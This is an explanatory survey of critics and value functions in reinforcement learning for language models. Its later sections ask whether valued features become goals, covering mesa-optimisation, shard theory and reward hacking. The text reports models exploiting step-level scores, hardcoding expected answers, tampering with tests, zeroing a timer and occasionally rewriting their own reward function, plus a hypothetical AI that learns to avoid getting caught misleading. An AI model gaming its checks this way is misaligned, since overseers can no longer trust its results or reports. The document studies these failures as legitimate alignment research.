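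A critic can get a high explained variance by separating hard questions from easy ones. Suppose the model solves half of the questions 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time. A critic that values every step of a solution at its question's solve rate has an explained variance of 0.81, but its values do not distinguish good steps from bad ones. TD-Gammon, by contrast, ranked moves well even though its value estimates were inaccurate.

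The critic's errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, while later steps are more varied.

They then replaced the critic with value estimates from nine continuations sampled from each step, and left the rest of PPO unchanged. Sampling them made each round of training up to five times slower. Even so, a model with 1.1 billion parameters matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, and the larger model in about two thirds. Since only the value estimates differed, the critic's errors had been limiting PPO's performance.

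### A critic that shortened the answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that standard PPO failed to train models to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. The model's responses quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped. The verifier checked only the final answer and did not reward brevity, so they looked for the cause in the critic.

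Developers often start the critic from a trained reward model, since both networks produce a number from a text. But the reward model has learned to score only complete answers, and it tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it serves as a critic, it relies on a spurious feature, how complete the text looks, so its estimates rise as the text gets longer even if the reasoning has not improved. Early tokens can then receive the highest advantages, and the language model can learn to write less.

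The critic's errors were also slow to correct, because its training targets used λ = 0.95 as well. For a token 100 places from the end, the final reward had a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the critic learned the values of earlier tokens almost entirely from its own estimates at later tokens.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy before PPO began, and they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a separate λ for the policy. The table shows accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

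| Method | λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% |
| PPO with the corrected critic | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| PPO with the corrected critic | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO with the corrected critic | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO with the corrected critic | 1 | 29.4% |

With λ at 1, the critic could not give undeserved credit to a phrase, but the advantages were noisier and accuracy was lower than with GRPO. Giving the critic's later estimates some weight worked better, once those estimates were reasonably accurate. With a 16,000-token limit, the corrected method scored 48.8 per cent and GRPO scored 38.9. The training questions were mostly mathematical, and on a set of science questions GRPO scored slightly higher, at 49.4 per cent to 48.8.

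*VAPO* (2025), from the company ByteDance, also adjusted λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

If the constant α is 0.05, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, so the final reward still counts in long answers. VAPO scored 60.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME, about ten points more than DAPO, the best earlier method without a critic. The comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because VAPO also used several other techniques, including some from DAPO.

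### Critics in 2026

Critics remain in use. *T1* (2026) trains agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, using PPO with a full-size critic trained before the policy. It sets λ to 1, so a poor critic can only add noise. A critic adds noise when its explained variance is below zero, because subtracting its estimates then makes the advantages more variable. *EVPO* found that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training.

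A method that credits steps by changes in the critic's estimate needs a more accurate critic. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested one such method on models that learn to use tools. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance was 0.52 after its initial training and eventually reached 0.79. The method overtook an existing PPO system at about the time explained variance passed 0.60, and the same happened with a 3-billion-parameter model. The timing fits the idea that the critic had become accurate enough, but both models were also improving in other ways.

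Ranking partial solutions is still difficult for standard critics. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) tested whether critics could pick the partial solution with the highest true value from a set of partial solutions to the same question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a standard PPO critic scored about 15 at the last point tested, while a new type of critic scored about 50. Given two partial solutions, the standard critic picked the better one 78 per cent of the time and the new critic did so 94 per cent of the time. The standard critic's error generally grew as the solution went on, as in the 2024 study.

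*TPPO* (2026) reduced this error by having the critic predict changes in value and add them up, instead of making a separate estimate at each token. Its critic was more accurate than the standard one at every point tested, although its error also increased towards the end of an answer.

### Rewarding each step

A process reward model also gives feedback before the final answer, by scoring each step of a solution. Developers often train it on steps that people have marked as right or wrong. If they then train a language model on its scores, writing high-scoring steps becomes an explicit goal. These scores need not have the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged.

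Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a process reward model that did well in ordinary tests. When it chose among 1,024 answers to each question in MATH, a set of competition problems, it was correct 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for taking the most common answer. But when they trained a language model on the sum of the step scores, the run collapsed after 25 training steps. By step 80, the language model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30 per cent, from 39.5 per cent before training.

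One training example shows why. The answer contained three steps that planned the solution and six that carried it out, some of them wrong. Each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores. The planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six solution steps got between −0.17 and −1.24. The model therefore learned to plan without solving anything. Planning steps had accompanied good solutions in the data, but they stopped being a sign of a good solution when the model could earn reward from planning alone.

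In a second kind of failure, the model put its whole answer into one very long step, because the advantage calculation penalised answers with more steps. In a third, the model wrote only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't take into account that no solution follows.

Cheng and colleagues fixed this by judging an answer by its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores, so more planning can't make up for a mistake. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice they used a smooth approximation to this rule. In the example, all nine steps then got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the lowest, −0.32.

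Training stayed stable for much longer and reached the same accuracy as training on verified answers in about 30 per cent as many steps. The model still began to exploit the scores at step 270, where the scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. An answer consisting only of "Thank you" contains no wrong steps, so the new rule does not penalise it.

Cheng and colleagues therefore added a verifier's reward for about 800 of the 8,000 training questions.

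| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Verified answers only | Step scores and 10% verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The percentages are averages over the five benchmarks for the best version saved during each run, so they leave out any later collapse. The combination did best for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of its lead came from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5 per cent and the other two methods scored 60. Across the remaining four benchmarks, it was less than one point ahead.

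Training could also collapse even with a few verified answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive answers had begun to pass the verifier, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses summed step scores and PPO's inaccurate critics together as biases in credit assignment, but they need different remedies. More accurate value estimates improved PPO, whereas an accurate critic would have made the problem with summed scores worse, because it would have correctly predicted a high reward for planning without solving.

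### Value signals inside the language model

A language model may estimate its own chance of success even if it has no critic. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) showed that probes on a model's activations can predict, before it starts writing, whether it will answer correctly. Success was harder to predict when the model reasoned at length. For one such model, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a more flexible probe scored 0.76 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

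Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that a probe could predict success from less than 1 per cent of the activations in a layer, which they called value neurons. On the same 0.5-to-1 measure, these neurons scored an average of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, while question length alone scored 0.62. Part of the signal may therefore reflect simple signs of difficulty.

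Xu and colleagues tested whether the model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1 per cent of them in one layer to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four choices of layer. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. In a separate test, removing value neurons hardly affected the recall of facts.

Xu and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence. The chosen neurons may include some with unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the model regardless of what they represent. Such damage also has more chances to cause an error in a long solution than in a short factual answer.

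*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) trained a probe to predict which of several plausible next tokens would lead to success. Using the probe to choose up to 64 tokens per answer raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.6 to 8.3), to 54.5 per cent. The probe's predictions evidently contained information about value that the model did not fully use when choosing tokens on its own.

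The best evidence that a model uses a signal comes from changing the signal and observing what the model does. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that even an almost perfect probe can find a direction that has no effect on the output. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a value signal in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player had to work out a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". They averaged the model's activations after the player had satisfied the rule and subtracted their average beforehand. The resulting direction also worked for rules they had not used to construct it.

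Adding this direction to the activations made the model more confident that its answers to mathematics problems were right, and less likely to go back and try something else. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. Adding the direction also led the model to write code with fewer explanatory comments.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in three models with 32 billion parameters. These models typically stated an answer about eight times before stopping, although in about 87 per cent of solutions they never changed it. Raising an internal confidence signal partway through shortened solutions by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four of the repeated answers, with little loss of accuracy. Lowering the signal lengthened solutions by about 2,500 tokens. A direction built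 from the difference between stopping and continuing also changed how often the models backtracked, but it did not change their reported confidence, so the two signals are at least partly distinct.

Reinforcement learning may build on a signal the model already has. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained models in a maze whose symbols had no good or bad associations. The activations associated with punishment also aligned with negative emotion concepts and promoted words about failure in unrelated tasks. The study interprets these activations as reflecting an estimate, present before the maze training, of how well things are going for the model's goals.

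Training can also attach value to something irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. Before training, that word had the highest internal value on the list in 21 per cent of tests, about the rate expected by chance. After training, the figure rose to 36.2 per cent.

The researchers then asked some of the trained models to use their preferred word in function and variable names while solving coding problems. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they had when the researchers raised the value signal directly. Other words had no such effect, and words that the models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. The preferred word had apparently made the models more confident in their code, even though it had nothing to do with whether the code was correct.

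When Jiang and colleagues raised the value signal on one of the options in the user's list, the model did not choose that option more often, so the signal is not a general measure of the model's preferences.

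## Do valued features become goals?

Jiang and colleagues found that an agent does not always pursue what its value function scores highly. AI alignment researchers disagree about what a learned value function makes an agent want. They often treat three separate questions as one: whether the value function scores a feature, whether the agent plans to obtain that feature, and whether the agent would still pursue it if it knew the feature no longer led to success.

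### Scored, planned for or kept

A researcher can test whether a value function scores a feature by changing the feature, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the value changes. Langosco and colleagues did roughly this with the coin in CoinRun, and the coin made no discernible difference. A successful probe for the feature is not enough to show that the function scores it, because that depends only on the function's output.

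An agent plans to obtain a feature if it picks actions because they lead to it. A chess program whose evaluation function has a term for central squares does this by construction, since its search picks lines that end with a better centre. A network that outputs moves directly might only have a habit of playing moves that usually lead to a better centre. A researcher could tell these apart by blocking the usual route to the feature and opening an unfamiliar one, without training the network further. A network that plans will take the new route if it understands it, while one that acts from habit will make the old moves. Researchers can also damage the network's representation of a later state and see whether its present action changes, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network Leela.

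Answering the last question requires a test in which the agent must choose between the feature and success, and knows it. The chess program chooses success, since it plays a checkmate that its search finds even if doing so gives up the centre. For other agents, the researcher has to confirm that the agent's predictions have changed, because an agent that still expects the feature to lead to success is mistaken about how to succeed. The CoinRun experiment did not test what the agent would have done if it had known that only the coin earned a reward.

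### Stand-ins for the intended goal

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training can produce an agent with a goal of its own. They consider a network that has learned to search through possible plans for one that does well on some objective. They call this network a mesa-optimiser and its objective O_mesa. Training scores behaviour by a different objective, O_base, which the developers choose:

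θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ is the network's weights, and π_θ is the policy they produce. Training compares networks only by how well their policies do on O_base. If two different objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, the formula does not favour the intended one.

An agent has proxy alignment if it pursues a stand-in for the intended goal and this works in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate two kinds with a cleaning robot. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the stand-in brings about the intended result. A robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean floors, but given the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again. In instrumental alignment, achieving the intended result is a means to the stand-in. A robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors as long as that is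 the easiest way to get dust, but if it finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead.

In the general case, a third factor increases both the stand-in and the intended goal. CoinRun fits this case because moving right led to both the wall and the coin. The agent that collected too many keys looks more like side-effect alignment, since collecting keys let it open chests.

Proxy alignment requires that *pursuing* the proxy lead to success in training. A correlation with winning in old games is not enough, so the queen sacrifice copied from masters' games would not qualify. Features that the agent still values after training on its own actions are harder to dismiss as accidents, but they may still fail in new conditions.

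Hubinger and colleagues expect such failures to be common because training data often fits many objectives, as it did in CoinRun. They conclude that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong objective. They count the possible objectives but don't estimate how likely training is to find each one. Training favours some objectives over others, as Brown and Young showed with mazes, and this bias might make the intended objective more or less likely.

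Limited ability can also hide a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists, so a better understanding of the world makes its behaviour worse.

The argument is about networks that have learned to search, whereas most game programs have search written into their code. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that built-in search may reduce the pressure on a network to learn its own. But in a program like AlphaZero, the network still supplies the values that the search maximises, so a stand-in can do harm even if the network contains no optimiser. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* replies more broadly to critics of the 2019 paper's assumptions. It treats the paper's arguments as illustrations, so refuting them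 would not show that a system is free of misaligned goals. This point about the burden of proof is fair, but it does not tell us how often misaligned goals will occur.

### Reward as a cause of values

In 2022 Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), argued that reward is not what trained agents optimise. His argument concerned policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplest form, they change the weights after an action a in state s by

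Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as a critic's prediction. The last factor is the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. If R is 1, b is 0.6 and α is 0.1, the weights change by 0.04 times the gradient. The reward determines how far the weights move and in which direction, but the network need not receive R as an input or represent it. If a robot gets a reward for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising litter and moving towards it.

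Turner and Quintin Pope applied similar reasoning to people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their view that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a tendency to seek friendship in similar situations.

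Shard theory and proxy alignment both predict that agents will value things that accompanied reward. But Hubinger and colleagues' account of proxy alignment describes an agent with one objective, while Turner and Pope's shard theory describes many influences that compete and become active in different situations. Brown and Young's agents valued several colours and shapes at once, and kept valuing some they had learned to value early long after those stopped earning rewards, which fits shard theory.

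Dependence on context is weaker evidence. TD-Gammon valued the 7 point only early in a game, but a perfect backgammon player would do the same. To show that a feature has become a value in its own right, one would need to find a situation where the agent pursues the feature even though it doesn't help with anything else the agent values.

A natural objection to Turner is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. He replies that the same argument would apply equally well to other goals. If the target is always the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects, so it should also produce agents that seek red objects. Hubinger and colleagues worried about the same ambiguity, but here reward itself is one of the goals the agent might learn.

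A more technical objection is that a policy-gradient method can train a network that learns from reward on its own. One critic gives the example of two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the levers then swap roles, it keeps pulling the left one forever. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained on many such swaps, pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and switches, even though its weights no longer change.

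The simple network has a fixed habit of pulling the left lever, while the network with memory stops when the evidence changes. This example shows that the training method alone does not determine whether an agent pursues reward. Turner's argument still holds against the claim that agents trained by reinforcement must, by definition, pursue reward.

Theories of human motivation also place two demands on "reward", which de Font Reaulx set out in a 2026 philosophy talk. Reward should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that drive learning, but it should also be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. Turner argues that a signal can drive learning without being something the learner values and tries to achieve.

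### Value functions as desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives the value function a larger role. He describes an agent with separate parts for predicting the world, estimating long-term reward, and issuing the reward. The agent observes only the rewards it actually gets and cannot check a hypothetical plan against the reward function, so it has to judge plans by its learned value function.

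On this account, changing a value changes what the agent wants. In *Plan for Mediocre Alignment of Brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines giving a person's concept of the moon a much higher value than anything else. He can't predict exactly what the person would do, but he expects the moon to become central to their plans, goals and even philosophy.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs, while finding a new activity pleasant changes their desires through something like temporal-difference learning. Beliefs can still affect decisions, because they determine what outcome the person expects from a plan.

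The separation explains how an agent could pursue something it knows to be useless. Suppose an agent has learned a value of 0.5 for holding a key, because half the keys it collected opened a chest worth 1. It then learns from a map that no chests remain. If it plans as far as opening a chest, it predicts no reward and leaves the key alone. If its planning stops at the key, it uses the stored value of 0.5 and goes to get the key. With a step size of 0.1, the stored value drops by a tenth each time the agent collects a useless key, so it takes 22 keys to fall below 0.05.

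Byrnes gives an everyday example of a means becoming an end. At first he took out his phone to check Twitter, but later he found himself reaching for it without knowing why. He doubts that the brain has any basic mechanism for separating preferences for means from preferences for ends. The value function stores a number for each and need not record where the number came from.

The account works best for agents that choose plans by their estimated value. It fits less well when a separate policy chooses the actions, as the passable wall in CoinRun showed. Language models trained with GRPO have no critic, so any desires they have must come from a source other than a learned value function. Byrnes is writing about a future kind of AI that would learn more like brains do.

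Byrnes uses the account to relate two kinds of failure. In goal misgeneralisation, training has not updated the agent's desires enough. In specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the letter of its reward in an unintended way, training has updated them but made things worse. Stopping the updates early could help with specification gaming, but the agent's desires would then depend on what it happened to learn first. An agent that understood its own training might also stop the updates itself by avoiding certain experiences, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to start wanting them.

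He also doesn't expect the intended desire always to come first. An AI that people reward for honesty might learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people's annoyance depends directly on catching it. One reply is that the AI might never learn to value not getting caught. It could avoid getting caught only because it predicts, when planning, that this would interfere with its other goals. The behaviour would look the same, but the value function would not score getting caught as a feature. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to remove the consequences of getting caught and see whether the AI still avoided it.

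### What AlphaGo gave up

If these accounts are right, an agent could accumulate many crude subgoals. The opposing view is that sufficiently strong optimisation for the final result removes them. Yudkowsky (2016), an early writer on the risks of AI, made a version of this argument in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Professionals had thought Lee was doing well in games that AlphaGo went on to win. Yudkowsky suggested that they had misjudged these games because strong human players usually build up a visible lead in territory, whereas AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning. Against a top professional, that chance apparently had little to do with visible territory, so AlphaGo gave up the lead.

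He contrasted this with early chess programs, whose moves people could explain by quirks such as not understanding the centre or moving the queen too often. As programs improved, such explanations no longer helped people predict their moves, and the best remaining explanation of a move was that it would lead to a win. So if a person can predict a systematic difference between a program's moves and winning moves, the program has a flaw.

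AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that this at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought AlphaGo might be "superhuman with bugs", and that its close games might come from a quirk of its search. Its slack moves when ahead somewhat support this. He maintained that the argument held for chess programs, which had been far stronger than people for years.

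KataGo fails Yudkowsky's test. It beats every professional in normal play, but a novice who has learned the ring attack can predict that it will neglect the ring. Chess programs have done better, but not perfectly. Fluri and colleagues found serious errors in Leela, though they had to compare hundreds of thousands of positions to find them.

The territory example shows that strong play doesn't require a feature that good human players rely on, but it doesn't rule out subgoals in AlphaGo. AlphaGo still had to evaluate unfinished positions, and its value network may have relied on features that nobody has named.

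Participants in several forum discussions disagreed about whether AlphaGo maximises anything or mostly executes habits. AlphaGo combined a value network, simulated games and a policy network that suggested normal-looking moves. One participant was surprised that adding the policy network made the program stronger, since a pure maximiser should not need habits. The main reply was that good habits make the search efficient. In a position from the AlphaGo paper, the policy network gave a probability of about 35 per cent to the move the search preferred, compared with less than 0.3 per cent if it had chosen evenly among the board's 361 points. The habits therefore direct the search without necessarily replacing its goal.

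Another participant expected AlphaGo to have many separate drives for different situations and no abstract desire to win. Someone replied that training would still push all of those drives towards winning. Both claims can be true. Leela's network, for example, shows signs of looking ahead, but its last layers favour safe moves so strongly that they override some correct sacrifices.

A similar dispute arose over AlphaZero. Turner argued that a search guided by a learned evaluation might pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces, instead of the true reward. A critic replied that a larger search corrects such errors, because in the limit it follows every line of play to the end and uses only real results. The critic is right about the limit, but no program gets near it in Go or chess. Even at 10 million visits per move, KataGo lost most of its games against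 the ring attack.

KataGo neglects rings because it wrongly evaluates them as safe. In most of the positions that Wang and colleagues examined, a larger search led it to a correct move, which helps to show that the neglect is an error rather than a goal. By contrast, scoring points is one of KataGo's goals, because its objective includes a small bonus for them.

Strong optimisation thus removes a crude subgoal when the search can check it against the result. When the search has to rely on the learned score, a stronger search may only get better at finding positions that the score overrates. Which happens depends on how far ahead the search reaches, not just on how strong the optimiser is.

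### Language models that game their tests

Since 2024, language models trained with reinforcement learning have often found unintended ways to pass their tests, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. Many people took this as evidence that the models pursue reward. Turner (2025) replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that it shows specification gaming. Appearing to satisfy the task in an unintended way is different from valuing the reward signal for its own sake.

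Turner's best evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards opportunities to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate counts against a strong drive to control the reward signal. It is weaker evidence about milder forms of reward-seeking, in which a model picks actions because it expects them to score well but leaves the scoring mechanism alone. Turner acknowledges having no experimental data on these.

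Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that reward was unlikely to become an agent's main goal because the agent would acquire other values before it knew what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen any existing thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously as a system's main goal.

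Some of those who replied to him take a middle position. One thinks that in some coding contexts OpenAI's o3 model in a sense wants to "solve the task", and that to meet its own idea of a solution, it will do unusual things that training never rewarded. That idea can include tampering with the tests, so it is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. The commenter doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward signal, but expects that stronger versions of this tendency could be dangerous for similar reasons.

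Another reply mentions a model that was asked to speed up a program and instead changed the timer to return zero. The model might have been trying to get a low reading, earn a high score or follow what it took to be the literal instruction. Turner points out that researchers can't reliably tell such motives apart, even from a model's written reasoning. A model that writes about getting a higher reward might use "reward" to mean doing the task well.

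A better test would separate the possible goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Researchers could tell the model that a second, hidden clock determines its score, and check that the model predicts no benefit from changing the visible timer. If it still changed the timer, it would be pursuing the timer's reading or the literal instruction rather than the score. If it stopped, it might have been pursuing the score, or it might have taken the mention of a hidden clock as a hint not to tamper. The researchers would therefore also need versions in which honest work lowers the score.
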